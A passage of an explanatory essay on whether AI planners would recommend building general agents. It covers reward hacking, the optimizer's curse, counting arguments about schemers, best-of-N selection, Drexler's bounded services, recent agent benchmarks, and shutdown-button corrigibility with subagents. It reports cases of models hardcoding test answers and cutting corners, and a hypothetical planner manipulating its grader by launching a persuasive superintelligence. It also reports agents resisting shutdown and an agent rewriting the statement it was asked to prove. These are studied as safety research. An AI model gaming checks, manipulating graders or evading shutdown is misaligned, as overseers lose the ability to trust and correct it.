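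A casual player replied that no instructions would let a beginner beat even a halfway decent opponent, because chess depends on calculating ahead and judging positions, and following written rules would take hours per move. Others were less sure. A far better book might teach a hundred new concepts as useful as the ones strong players already have, and nobody knows how much a beginner could gain from it.

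The discussion then turned to a narrower idea, a memorised sequence of moves that would leave the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen few sensible replies. One participant calculated that if each of 40 moves is 98% predictable, the whole line comes up only about 45% of the time. They also searched a database for an opening with very predictable replies, but the best one they found had a 20% chance of going as planned after six moves, and the person who had suggested the idea gave it up.

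If someone writing a book to help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen at chess could predict his moves perfectly, half a page would be enough to list the beginner's moves. The length of a plan therefore seems to depend less on how many situations are possible than on how uncertain the planner is about which of them will occur. A planner that knows more about the world needs fewer branches in its plan, but it has to do some of the reasoning that the plan would otherwise contain. To predict Carlsen perfectly, it would need something like a full simulation of him.

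Soares accepted much of this. He agreed that it was plausible to compress chess plans without a full reasoner, that there are degrees of compression in between, and that he had oversimplified. He had wanted to show that "my AI only generates plans" doesn't answer the safety question. People still have to ask how the planner compressed the plan, what thinking the plan involves, and why that thinking should lead to good outcomes.

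He had made a larger exception in his original comment. It wasn't obvious to him that a plan to cure cancer would need to contain a reasoner, because "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error" might be enough. Such a plan would test every compound on a list and keep the ones that kill tumours and spare patients, which takes a great many observations but hardly any thought. He was more worried about *pivotal acts*, actions big enough to change humanity's position with respect to AI, and knew of none that looked as easy. Curing cancer is the usual illustration of the argument, but one of the argument's main proponents isn't sure that it applies there.

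### A longer twin for every plan

The Wentworth character claimed that most plans likely to work involve something that chooses actions for their consequences. Another commenter on Raemon's dialogue thought this true only of most *simple* plans. For every plan to build a powerful agent to solve the problem, there should be another, perhaps very complicated, plan to do directly whatever the agent would have done. If the second plan covers every observation the agent might make, it has the same chance of success, so S(π) alone ranks the two equally. The commenter suggested that the hard problems may be exactly those where leaving out the agent makes the plan much longer. This partly answers Ngo's question about what separates curing cancer from beating a grandmaster, but it addresses only how much a problem requires a reasoner, not how dangerous the reasoner would be.

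Someone replied that the twin makes no practical difference. If the space of plans is finite, for example because of a page limit, it excludes very long plans. If the space is infinite, talking about "most" plans requires giving each plan a weight, and the weighting will favour simple plans. A real planner has limited memory and time, so it will find the agent long before it could write out the twin.

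The twin is also no safer than the agent. If the agent would seize a laboratory in some situation, the twin contains an instruction to seize it in that situation. A reader could in principle find and delete that instruction, which isn't possible with a choice an agent has yet to make, but nobody is going to read a billion entries.

### Who does the reasoning

The reasoner need not be a new program or work without supervision. Chapman pointed out that people who use plans are intelligent and can generally be relied on to act sensibly, so a plan can be drastically simpler than the activity it describes. It only has to cover the points where the right course isn't clear. For example, a plan to fund three laboratories can be short because it lets their directors choose the experiments. Firms similarly hire managers because no contract could cover every case.

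If length were all that mattered, the plan that uses the human team would often be chosen. It can refer to people who already exist, whereas a plan to launch a new kind of reasoner has to include its design. Soares stressed how hard it is to specify a working mind. He doubted that an oracle would be the first to invent one, and expected the first to be a system that had learned for a long time in many environments. People could then allow the oracle to recommend plans that use this system, but the system's goals might be hard to identify or to separate from the rest of its workings. The paperclip script was short because it called a model that the owner already had. Any capable agent that is already available shortens agent-building plans in the same way.

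The reasoner could also be the original planner. One person in the chess discussion imagined an oracle whose plan was to open with a pawn move, look at the board and ask for another plan, and wondered whether oracles were allowed to do that. The small, slow plan that Jonsson and Backstrom describe works the same way, and they noticed that it may never reach the goal. Suppose the goal takes a single step, and there is also a switch that has nothing to do with the goal. Whether the switch is on or off, the planner recommends flipping it and then taking the step. Each plan is correct, but someone who carries out only the first instruction before asking again will flip the switch forever. A planner that always returns the shortest plan avoids this.

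Asking the planner again lets a person see each step before it happens and refuse it. But it also brings back Soares's worry about live observations. If the planner scores each answer by whether it will eventually lead to a cure, the planner and the person who follows its advice together behave like an agent, and only the person can object.

A planner will recommend an unsupervised program only if it scores higher than a team of scientists or repeated questions to the planner. The program's most obvious possible advantage is speed. A thousand decisions take nearly three years if each waits a day for approval, but about 17 minutes if a program makes each one in a second. That difference could decide which plan ranks first if the experiments take seconds or the question sets a deadline, though it hardly matters if the experiments take months.

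## The objection that trained planners do not look for the best possible plan

Whether a plan ranks highest matters only if the planner ranks plans, and the systems people now ask for plans mostly don't. A language model writes a plan a few letters at a time, following patterns in its training data, and further training by its developers makes it more likely to give answers that people or automatic tests score well. Someone who asks it how to cure a disease gets something like what a research director would write, perhaps better. It never goes through the whole set Π and picks the plan with the highest score. Critics therefore think the optimal plan is the wrong thing to reason about.

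Richard Ngo raised this objection in the discussion of Raemon's dialogue. He granted that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous whatever its task, but asked how agentic the *first* system able to do a useful task would have to be. Humans took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them more for building civilisations than for mathematics. An AI might have the opposite strengths. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do the tasks better, but he doubted that a system had to be highly agentic to do them very well, so training for very good results needn't produce a highly agentic system.

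### What reward does to a planner

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Textbooks describe the purpose as maximising reward, but a trained planner may not look for the plan that would earn the most. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that expecting it to do so confuses how training changes a system with what the system then tries to do. In his example, someone presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen habits such as recognising and grabbing rubbish, but give the AI no particular reason to seize the button. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, although maximising it is not their main aim.

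Much of this is irrelevant to planners. The argument in numbered steps does not depend on the planner wanting reward. It depends only on training making successful plans more common, and Turner agrees that reward can do that.

Turner's remarks about exploration are a better objection. Some textbook methods, such as value iteration, provably reach the best possible behaviour. Value iteration keeps a table with a value for every situation and passes the value of a distant reward back, step by step, to the situations that lead to it. Turner points out that if people learned like this, they would be compelled to go and get a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world. But real learners learn from what they have tried, so a language model that never writes an agent-building plan during training never gets a reward for one, however well it would have worked.

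That protection weakens once the model writes such a plan that scores well, because the same process then makes similar plans more likely. Turner also added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to "model-free" methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning ahead. One critic complained that the exceptions include AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches many moves ahead and trains its network to imitate the results of the search, so a planner built like that would come much closer to seeking the best plan.

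Turner has since distinguished two meanings of "reward hacking". One is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting one's own reward function. He thinks there is still little evidence of this. The other is finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. He says this happens often, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, cut corners more than any other released model he had used. Few programmers would submit such a program as finished work, so training on task success can evidently move a model some way from what people normally write.

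### Searching hard for a high score

Turner also objects to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another part grades them. No grader is perfect, and the harder the proposer searches for a high grade, the more its choice depends on the grader's mistakes. Statisticians and economists call this effect the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose a plan's grade is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of equal width. The best-graded of 10 plans will have a true quality about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and its grade will overstate that quality by another 1.1. With 1,000 plans, both figures rise to about 2.3, so the chosen plan is better but its grade is less accurate. If a few plans produce enormous errors, for instance by confusing or manipulating the grader, a long enough search will return one of those, and its quality may be terrible.

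Turner illustrates this with a boy whose only aim is to choose plans that his mother would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. At first he works hard. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Eventually he looks for any input that makes his model of her give a huge rating. A boy who cares about working hard itself has no reason to look for such inputs.

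Turner doesn't think the best-scoring plan is safe. In a footnote, the superintelligent version of the boy considers a short program that would start on the school's computers, copy a superintelligence elsewhere and have it persuade his mother to give a high rating. Turner thinks nobody should build a system that searches all possible plans for the highest-scoring one, and that sensible agents wouldn't choose to think that way. He says he usually considers at most three plans himself.

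One critic answered that planning may be too useful to give up, and that people who don't see the danger may still build planners that search for the best plan. Another expected a system that searched less to lose to one that searched more. Turner expected the opposite, because a system that searches everything also has to spend effort defending itself against its own worst ideas. Neither side offered measurements. But the critics' argument didn't require an exhaustive search, and one of them pointed out that even people who think up only a few ideas sometimes start cults.

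### Why "most plans" depends on the measure

The Wentworth character in Raemon's dialogue claimed that most plans that might work acquire resources in unfriendly ways. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which parodies an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about *schemers*, AIs that pretend to share people's aims while pursuing others. Carlsmith's argument is roughly that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty, so training will probably produce a schemer.

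A neural network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers of up to four digits learns to add pairs it has not seen. Counting functions would lead us to expect it to fail on new pairs. Huge numbers of functions get all 992 right, and almost all of those are wrong nearly everywhere else, because nothing constrains their other answers. Researchers can deliberately produce networks that score almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new pairs, and ordinary training passes close to such networks without producing them.

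A reader objected that machine learning researchers had spent years finding methods that avoid this failure, so their success doesn't show that expecting the failure was silly. That is a fair point about scheming, where nobody knows whether the methods work. But the parody does show that the number of ways to do something badly is a poor guide to how often a trained system does it badly.

Bertrand's paradox, which *counting arguments in ai safety* applies to AI, illustrates the general problem. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it passes through a random point on a radius at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. Each method treats different things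 as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use.

The claim about "most plans" has the same gap. Agent-building plans might be common in Bensinger's random draw, which favours short plans, but rare among the plans that a particular model writes. How often the model writes them is what matters for a trained planner.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that friendly goals are rare under almost any measure, unless someone builds very specific information into the measure. The author replied that probably only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. The author still considered counting *some* evidence, but thought it was weaker evidence the further the method of counting is from how developers train these systems.

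The objection applies to planners that draw plans from a learned distribution, which includes every language model. It wouldn't apply to a planner that found π*, because the weighting doesn't change which plan is optimal.

### How much selection best-of-N can apply

A planner that samples can still choose among its samples. A common method is *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program keeps the best. There is a simple limit on how far this can move the result. If agent-building plans make up a fraction p of what the model writes, the chance that at least one appears among N samples is

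1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most N × p.

So best-of-N can make a kind of plan at most N times as common. Selection is usually measured in bits, where each bit doubles how common something can become, so the limit is log2(N) bits. A choice among 1,000 samples applies at most about 10 bits. (Proposals for quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of plans, rely on a similar limit.)

The table gives the worst case, in which the score puts any agent-building plan above every plan without one.

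| Share of agent-building plans in what the model writes | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The objection holds for the bottom row, where even 1,000 samples hardly matter, but not for the top row, where sampling leads a model that almost always writes ordinary plans to almost always recommend an agent. Which row applies depends on what the model learned to write. The owner in the paperclip story got the script on the second request, without any sampling, because people who know about language models might well suggest such a script. Models are more likely to suggest one now that developers train some of them to launch subagents.

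Selection can also accumulate over several rounds of training. A developer could take the best of 10 answers to each question, train the model until it writes such answers routinely, and repeat the process. Each round can make a kind of plan up to 10 times as common, a gain of 3.3 bits, so after six rounds it could be a million times as common, provided it started at one in a million or less. Best-of-N would need a million samples per question to do this. But if a kind of plan starts at one in a million, the model has to write about a million plans before it can expect to produce one. Checking that many plans is easy when a computer can check each in seconds, as with many programming tasks, but impractical when each check is a clinical trial.

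Users also select among answers. Someone who rejects nine answers and keeps the tenth has applied up to 3.3 bits of selection through that choice alone. They may have applied more, because the rejections also change the distribution that the model's later answers come from. Asking "Whats a better way?" tells the model to move away from the ordinary answer.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can search among a handful of approaches by proposing several and abandoning the ones that look bad. Their written working doesn't show how much this search contributes to the result, because a model that had only learned to imitate people's problem-solving would also write text that looks like weighing options. Tests of the model's final recommendations are more informative.

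### Whether training can find rare plans

Raemon worried that people would have to read an enormous number of plans to find a good one. A commenter under Raemon's dialogue didn't see why it mattered whether good plans were 1% of the total or one in ten billion. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits in the first case and about 33 in the second, which didn't seem to him like a difference in kind. He thought anyone who could tell good plans from bad ones could train a model to find the good ones.

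Another commenter asked how this would work if judging a plan took ten hours of thought. By his count, getting a single approved example would take 100 million samples, or more than 100,000 years of judging. (One in ten billion would make it about 11 million years.)

The answer was that people can rank failures. In an earlier experiment, people had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing the better attempt from each pair they were shown. If they had only told the robot whether each attempt was a successful backflip, it might never have learned, because it would hardly ever have succeeded. With comparisons, it could improve from its first clumsy attempts. People could also mark the part of a plan they disliked, or have a capable AI predict their verdicts.

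The sceptic thought that rankings would help, but not enough. A Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert program needs only about 16 bits of selection to win half of them. Yet selecting its wins can't produce a strong player, because it loses for reasons built into how it plays. He suspected that an AI would propose plans with agents in them for similarly deep reasons, and would avoid them only by luck. His opponent conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic and guessed that the real figure was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, but still saw no fundamental obstacle, since the methods were improving.

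A third participant pointed out that judges make mistakes. If good plans are one in ten billion and the judge wrongly approves one bad plan in a million, about 10,000 bad plans pass for every good one. Such a judge supplies at most about 20 bits of selection. A second check helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

The same arithmetic applies to safe plans and to plans that build agents. If training can make one-in-ten-billion safe plans routine, then training on task success could do the same for agent-building plans, provided they succeed more often. This may even be easier, because a computer can often check whether a program works but can't check whether a plan is safe. If training can't reach such rare plans, there is good reason to expect planners to stay close to what people write, but then training can't be relied on to find rare safe plans either.

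### Watching plans change as selection rises

Researchers could test much of this by giving a model a fixed set of tasks, sampling 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 plans for each, and recording how often the highest-scoring plan launches an agent. Let p be the share for a single sampled plan. If the share stays at p as the number of samples N grows, launching an agent doesn't affect the score, and we can learn little about this planner from the optimal plan. If it climbs along 1 − (1 − p)^N, plans that launch agents score higher, and more selection will produce more of them. Repeating the test at several points during reinforcement learning would show whether training raises p itself. The tasks should vary in difficulty because, if the argument is right, the share will climb fastest where ordinary plans usually fail.

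Belrose and Pope make a different prediction. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect a very large N to produce absurd plans, such as constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, but not plans to hack the server or blackmail the administrators. The classifier learned from past plans and lawsuits, so words about cleaning and checking lower its estimate more than a description of a clever crime would.

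This fits Turner's view that hard search exploits the grader, except that the result is useless rather than powerful. This outcome depends on a grader that only reads the plan. If the score comes from running the plan, in a realistic simulation or against automatic tests of the result, a plan that does nothing scores badly and a program that keeps adjusting until it succeeds may score very well. The experiment would therefore need both kinds of score. It would also cover only about 10 bits of selection, so a plan with a one-in-a-billion starting probability would almost certainly not appear, even if it scored higher than everything else.

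## The objection that a general agent is rarely the cheapest route

Even a very thorough search might not produce a plan to build a general agent, because such an agent takes a lot of resources to build and most jobs use only a small part of what it can do. Critics who make this objection reject step 2 of the numbered argument, at least for most goals.

### Services with budgets and deadlines

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) made the fullest case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from how people develop and use AI systems. Developers build a system to perform a task, such as translating a page or designing an aircraft part, and Drexler calls this work a service. If somebody needs a new service, other AI systems help to develop it. Together, these systems could do anything that a superintelligent agent could do, though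 no single system would have all the abilities. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

Drexler expects people to use stable agents for particular jobs. But he argues that nobody would have a strong practical reason to build a single general system that improves itself and pursues goals in the world, because the services would already do everything useful that it could.

A typical service delivers a limited result by a certain time with limited resources. A translation program is finished once it has translated the sentence, and gathering more computers or guarding itself against shutdown would only waste effort. Drexler therefore thinks instrumental convergence holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration.

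A narrow subject isn't enough to make a goal bounded in this sense. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom's agent that counts its 32 paperclips again and again has the same problem. It would stop if each count carried a penalty or if the task had a fixed end time.

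Drexler also disputes the idea that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation program can't plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use computing power without improving the translation. The harder developers optimise, the more of these unneeded abilities they remove. His argument requires the task to have limits in space, time and scope, and the score to penalise resource use and unintended effects on people. The medical question is usually posed as finding the plan *most likely* to cure the disease, a measure that penalises neither.

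Drexler uses curing cancer as a test case. Soares had opened a draft paper with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. He pointed out that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody needs to give one system the whole job. Different AI systems could invent laboratory techniques, model cells, decide which proposals to fund and treat patients, and even one diagnostic test draws on many separate specialities. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as the law already generally requires. No component would have curing cancer as its goal, so none would have a reason to kidnap people for it. Soares later allowed that fast trial and error might be enough for cancer.

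Part of this reply is now out of date. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system to learn. Developers have since trained general language models on text from every field at once, and they sell agents built on those models.

### Ngo's list of tasks

If Drexler is right, the argument about planners fails for most of the jobs that people want done. To find out where it starts to hold, Ngo proposed a list of tasks under Raemon's dialogue, in place of "cure cancer". The list runs from beating a grandmaster, where the argument fails, to taking over the galaxy, where Ngo conceded that it holds. The tasks in between include founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar one, taking over the USA and solving the alignment problem.

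The most useful answers were about creating a billion-dollar company. One commenter thought a special-purpose program that was very good at trading shares might manage it. But if the company had to sell a real product in an established industry with plenty of competitors, the same commenter thought only a dangerous system could succeed, because outwitting competitors is similar to outwitting people in general. Someone else suggested that the easiest way would be to start a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation, which is a terrible plan but needs no agent. So a special-purpose program may be enough for the task as stated but fail once someone adds the requirements they had in mind.

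Another commenter observed that a person who had to be good at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study the game. The commenter was arguing that capable systems seek resources whenever the direct route is hard. But Stockfish is a specialised tool that can only play chess, so the example also supports Drexler. Using Stockfish was the easiest route because somebody had already built it.

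Ngo's own answer used the economic idea of *comparative advantage*, which is about what someone does relatively well compared with others, whatever their overall ability. He didn't expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by 2022 standards, but he hoped that, relative to humans, it would be much better at science than at taking over the world. He thought this was close to what people mean when they call a system less agentic.

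Ngo also expected systems to become general enough at some point that this reasoning would stop being useful. For example, a system that is a hundred times better than people at chemistry and twice as good at politics has its comparative advantage in chemistry, but being twice as good at politics may be enough.

### A small model with invented numbers

A planner has two ways to cure a disease. The specialist route uses existing laboratories and narrow programs, succeeds with probability 0.60 and costs 1 unit. The agent-building route creates a general agent, succeeds with probability 0.70 and costs 5 units. All of these numbers are invented. The score of a plan is

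S = p − λc,

where p is the probability of success, c is the cost and λ (lambda) is how much probability the person asking would give up to save one unit of cost.

| Scoring and price | Specialist route | Agent-building route | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (λ = 0) | 0.60 | 0.70 | Agent |
| λ = 0.05, agent costs 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Specialist |
| λ = 0.05, agent hired for 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.625 | Agent |

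Building the agent ranks higher whenever its extra chance of success, here 0.10, is larger than λ times its extra cost. If the other route costs 1 and λ is 0.05, the agent ranks higher at any total cost below 3. At a total cost of 5, it ranks higher only if λ is below 0.025. Costs that both routes share, such as the same clinical trials, cancel out.

The number of tasks also matters, because one agent can do many. Suppose that building the agent takes 4 of its 5 units and running it takes 1 unit per disease, while every disease needs its own specialist route at 1 unit. With two diseases, the agent uses 4/2 + 1 = 3 units per disease, and the two routes score the same. With three or more, the agent scores higher. The agent can also score higher on a single disease if that disease is hard enough. If the specialists' chance of success is only 0.05 and the agent's is 0.50, the agent scores 0.25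 and the specialists score 0, even with all 5 of the agent's units counted against that one disease.

Much depends on what c measures. If it counts only the money the person asking has to spend, an agent that earns or steals its own funds looks cheap, which is why Drexler wants c to include effects on people as well. Penalizing the planner's own thinking could backfire. One of Raemon's commenters expected a planner with a heavy penalty on its thinking time to suggest ways of connecting itself to an agent, because the agent would do the thinking later without adding to the planner's penalty.

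### The reply that agents win anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one to expect agents to beat tools. The economic reason is that people slow things down. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If human checks account for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. As the program gets faster, removing the person eliminates a larger share of the remaining delay.

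Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human picked from several moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. He adds that people really want results rather than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination without driving there.

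Drexler accepts part of this, since he expects AI to take control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance and financial trading. But he sees little pressure to hand over slower strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options. That argument mostly applies to medical research, where a day's wait for approval hardly matters when a trial takes months.

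Gwern's technical reason is that choosing what to look at next is a powerful way to learn. For example, a drug might work only above some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows whether a given dose works. Finding the threshold to the nearest milligram takes about 1,000 tests if they must all be chosen in advance, but only 10 if the tester sees each result before choosing the next dose, starting with 500, then trying 250 or 750, and so on. Gwern cites a general result of this kind and many cases in which neural networks improved once they could choose their own data or computations. AlphaGo, for instance, learned from human games to play at a professional level, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

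The dose-finding program is an agent because each result changes what it does next, but both it and AlphaGo are extremely narrow. These examples are good evidence that systems which act and adapt beat systems which don't, but they don't help much in judging whether a general agent beats a specialised one, and Drexler's services can include specialised agents.

Gwern also argues, more abstractly, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by choosing only to communicate. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. In the model above, the argument implies that the agent's p is at least as high as the specialist's, but it doesn't affect c. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train, but he expects the gains to outgrow these drawbacks as hardware improves and the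 tasks become more valuable.

### When the agent already exists

The short post *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect that building an agent would take few resources. A planner usually has to find a plan that the person in charge can carry out with the resources they have. One of those resources is the planner itself, which may be the most capable thing the person owns. For almost any goal, then, the best plan could be to turn the planner into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without saying so, by having the person consult the planner constantly and always follow its advice.

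A reader objected that a tool told to do some finite thing and stop wouldn't create agents, because that would disobey the "stop". Someone replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits the planner, not what the plan contains. The reply seems right. The objection works if the limit applies to the job itself (make a million paperclips and stop), which is Drexler's condition again.

When the post appeared, a capable planner and the agent it might become were both hypothetical. People can now rent agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories are making AI more agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense. Someone who wants to cure a disease therefore pays only to use an agent, while the laboratories and their investors pay to invent it.

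### General agents against specialised systems

*BIABench* (2026) is a fairly direct test of whether specialised agents outperform general ones. It gave six AI agents 16 tasks in analysing microscope images, such as counting cells and tracking bacteria. Three were general programming agents (Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek Harness) and three were designed for biology (Biomni, CopilotJ and Agentic-J). All six used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and tried every task three times. A general agent had the best average score, or tied for it, on 14 of the 16 tasks. The largest lead was 0.32, for tracking bacteria. The biology agents showed no advantage on the five tasks with three-dimensional images, where the difference ranged from 0.13 in favour of the general agents to 0.02 in favour of the biology agents.

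The comparison is a little unfair to the biology agents, because their developers designed some of them to work with a person, and here they worked alone. The model was the same throughout, so the comparison covers only the instructions and tools around it.

Specialising the model itself hasn't clearly helped in medicine. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models read biomedical articles critically. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models with extra biomedical training often scored about the same as the general models they came from, as with MedGemma and Gemma 3, and in several cases they scored worse. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that general and specialist models also didn't differ significantly on questions about medical images when they worked within multi-agent frameworks. But the specialists were fairly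 small, and nobody had optimised them for multi-step reasoning. The result may partly reflect how much more money goes into general models. That is an advantage for anyone choosing between them today, but it doesn't show that specialisation is a bad idea.

The evidence from drug discovery is thinner. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that completed all 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks in BioML-Bench, including nine in drug discovery and six in protein engineering. The team did better overall than other agents with the same computing power. But each task ends in a predictive model, which is still far from being a drug. The two routes can also overlap, since the general agents here build specialised programs, much as Drexler's development services would.

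*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which a general model coordinates two specialised models, one for heart ultrasound reports and one for images of the heart's electrical activity. The specialised models send their diagnoses with a confidence score, and the general model uses them to judge, for example, how severe a case is. A planner with access to both kinds of model could well recommend a mixture like this.

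### What a general agent costs in mathematics

Mathematics has the clearest scores, because a program called Lean can check a formal proof line by line. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, gave Claude Code, running on the general model Claude Opus 4.5, tools for working with Lean but did no special training. The agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. The specialised system AxiomProver also solved all 12, and another specialised system, Aristotle, solved 10. The agent was faster than AxiomProver on seven problems, but it needed 34 hours for the hardest one, which took AxiomProver less than nine.

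The agent solved only four problems without a tool that first drafts an ordinary written proof. With the tool, it solved 11, and it solved the last one when a subagent took over the key step. But the drafting tool was itself made of general models, with one copy of Gemini 3 Pro writing proofs and another checking them. Liu and colleagues found that on one problem, none of ten independent drafts led to a formal proof, but a single draft corrected after each check did after five rounds. This is only one problem, but it fits Gwern's view that adapting to results beats a fixed set of attempts.

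The budget was about $50 for most problems, $300 for one hard problem and $1,000 for the hardest, or roughly $1,800 for all 12. Liu and colleagues say these figures show relative effort and aren't exact. They compare the systems' times but not their costs, so a specialised prover could still be cheaper per problem, not counting the cost of training it. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), several other recent tools for mathematicians also rely on off-the-shelf coding agents with no extra training.

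Liu and colleagues also used their agent with two human experts to formalise a recent research result, producing more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks of intermittent work. The agent sometimes noticed that a statement it had to prove was false and rewrote it, whereas earlier provers could only try to prove a statement or its opposite. This is very useful in research when experts are there to read the new version. In an unsupervised system, changing the task could be a serious fault, and a specialised prover can't do it.

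### Which conditions favour each route

If a request mentions only the chance of success, λ is zero, and a plan that builds the agent is preferred even if its chance of success is 0.601 and the alternative's is 0.600. Drexler's reasoning doesn't apply in that case, because the score doesn't penalize surplus ability. It applies again if the request includes a budget and a deadline, provided that the budget covers what the plan takes from other people as well as what it spends.

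When plans are also scored on the resources they use, specialists do best on small, well-understood jobs. Free chess programs can beat a grandmaster, for example, so that job doesn't need a general agent. A general agent has the advantage on a large job with many different parts, since someone would otherwise have to find or build a specialist for each part and fit them together. If specialists almost always fail at a job, the general agent scores better almost regardless of the resources it uses. Those are the jobs that most worry people like Soares.

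The price of an agent has probably changed the most since Drexler wrote. In the model, an agent became the cheapest route once it cost less than 3 units, and a laboratory that can rent one for $50 a problem pays far less than it would cost to invent one. Drexler conceded that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that somebody would probably build such agents unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then the world would have AI-based security services strong enough to cope with them.

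Drexler's claim that useful work comes in bounded jobs has held up better than his claim that specialized systems would do it. The agent that solved the Putnam problems was general, but it provided a bounded service in his sense, because it had a budget for each problem and Lean determined when a proof was finished.

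## Whether a planner's limits pass to the agents it builds

The limits on the agent that solved the Putnam problems came from outside it. When a planner designs an agent, any limits have to be part of the design, so a planner with limits may not pass them on. Karnofsky assumed something close to the opposite about tools that improve themselves.

The limits researchers discuss most are corrigibility (not resisting correction, modification or shutdown), boundedness (a restriction on how far a system pursues its goal) and myopia (caring only about the immediate step or output). A planner can have all three and still return a plan for an agent that has none of them. Most of the research is about agents that build other agents, so it may not apply directly to planners.

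### Shutdown commands

A planner that doesn't act can't resist being switched off, but switching it off won't stop a research program it designed if someone has already launched it. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *The subagent problem is really hard* that this problem is the main obstacle to turning AIs off. An off button is trivial to install, and designers can give an AI a motive to let people press it, but pressing it achieves little once the AI's subagents are doing the work.

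Armstrong was also one of the four authors of the paper that defined the problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a utility function, U_N, which is their first attempt to describe what they want and may be wrong. They need a complete utility function U that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
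2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions. The obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

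*Utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong devised, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same utility either way. Let a be an action the agent takes before it knows whether anyone will press the button, and let U_S be a utility function that rewards a safe shutdown. Then

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

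E is the expected value given the condition after the bar. The term f(a) adds the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the value it expected from the shutdown.

This removes the incentive to pay anything to change the chance of a press, but it fails the fourth condition. Soares and colleagues illustrate the failure with a construction project. The agent writes the software that controls the heavy machinery, and can either make the machines halt when someone presses the button or leave that feature out. Suppose that including it costs 1 unit of U_N in time and effort, and that machines which keep running after a press cost 1,000 units of U_S. With these invented numbers, the agent's calculation is:

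| | Machines that halt | Machines that don't |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
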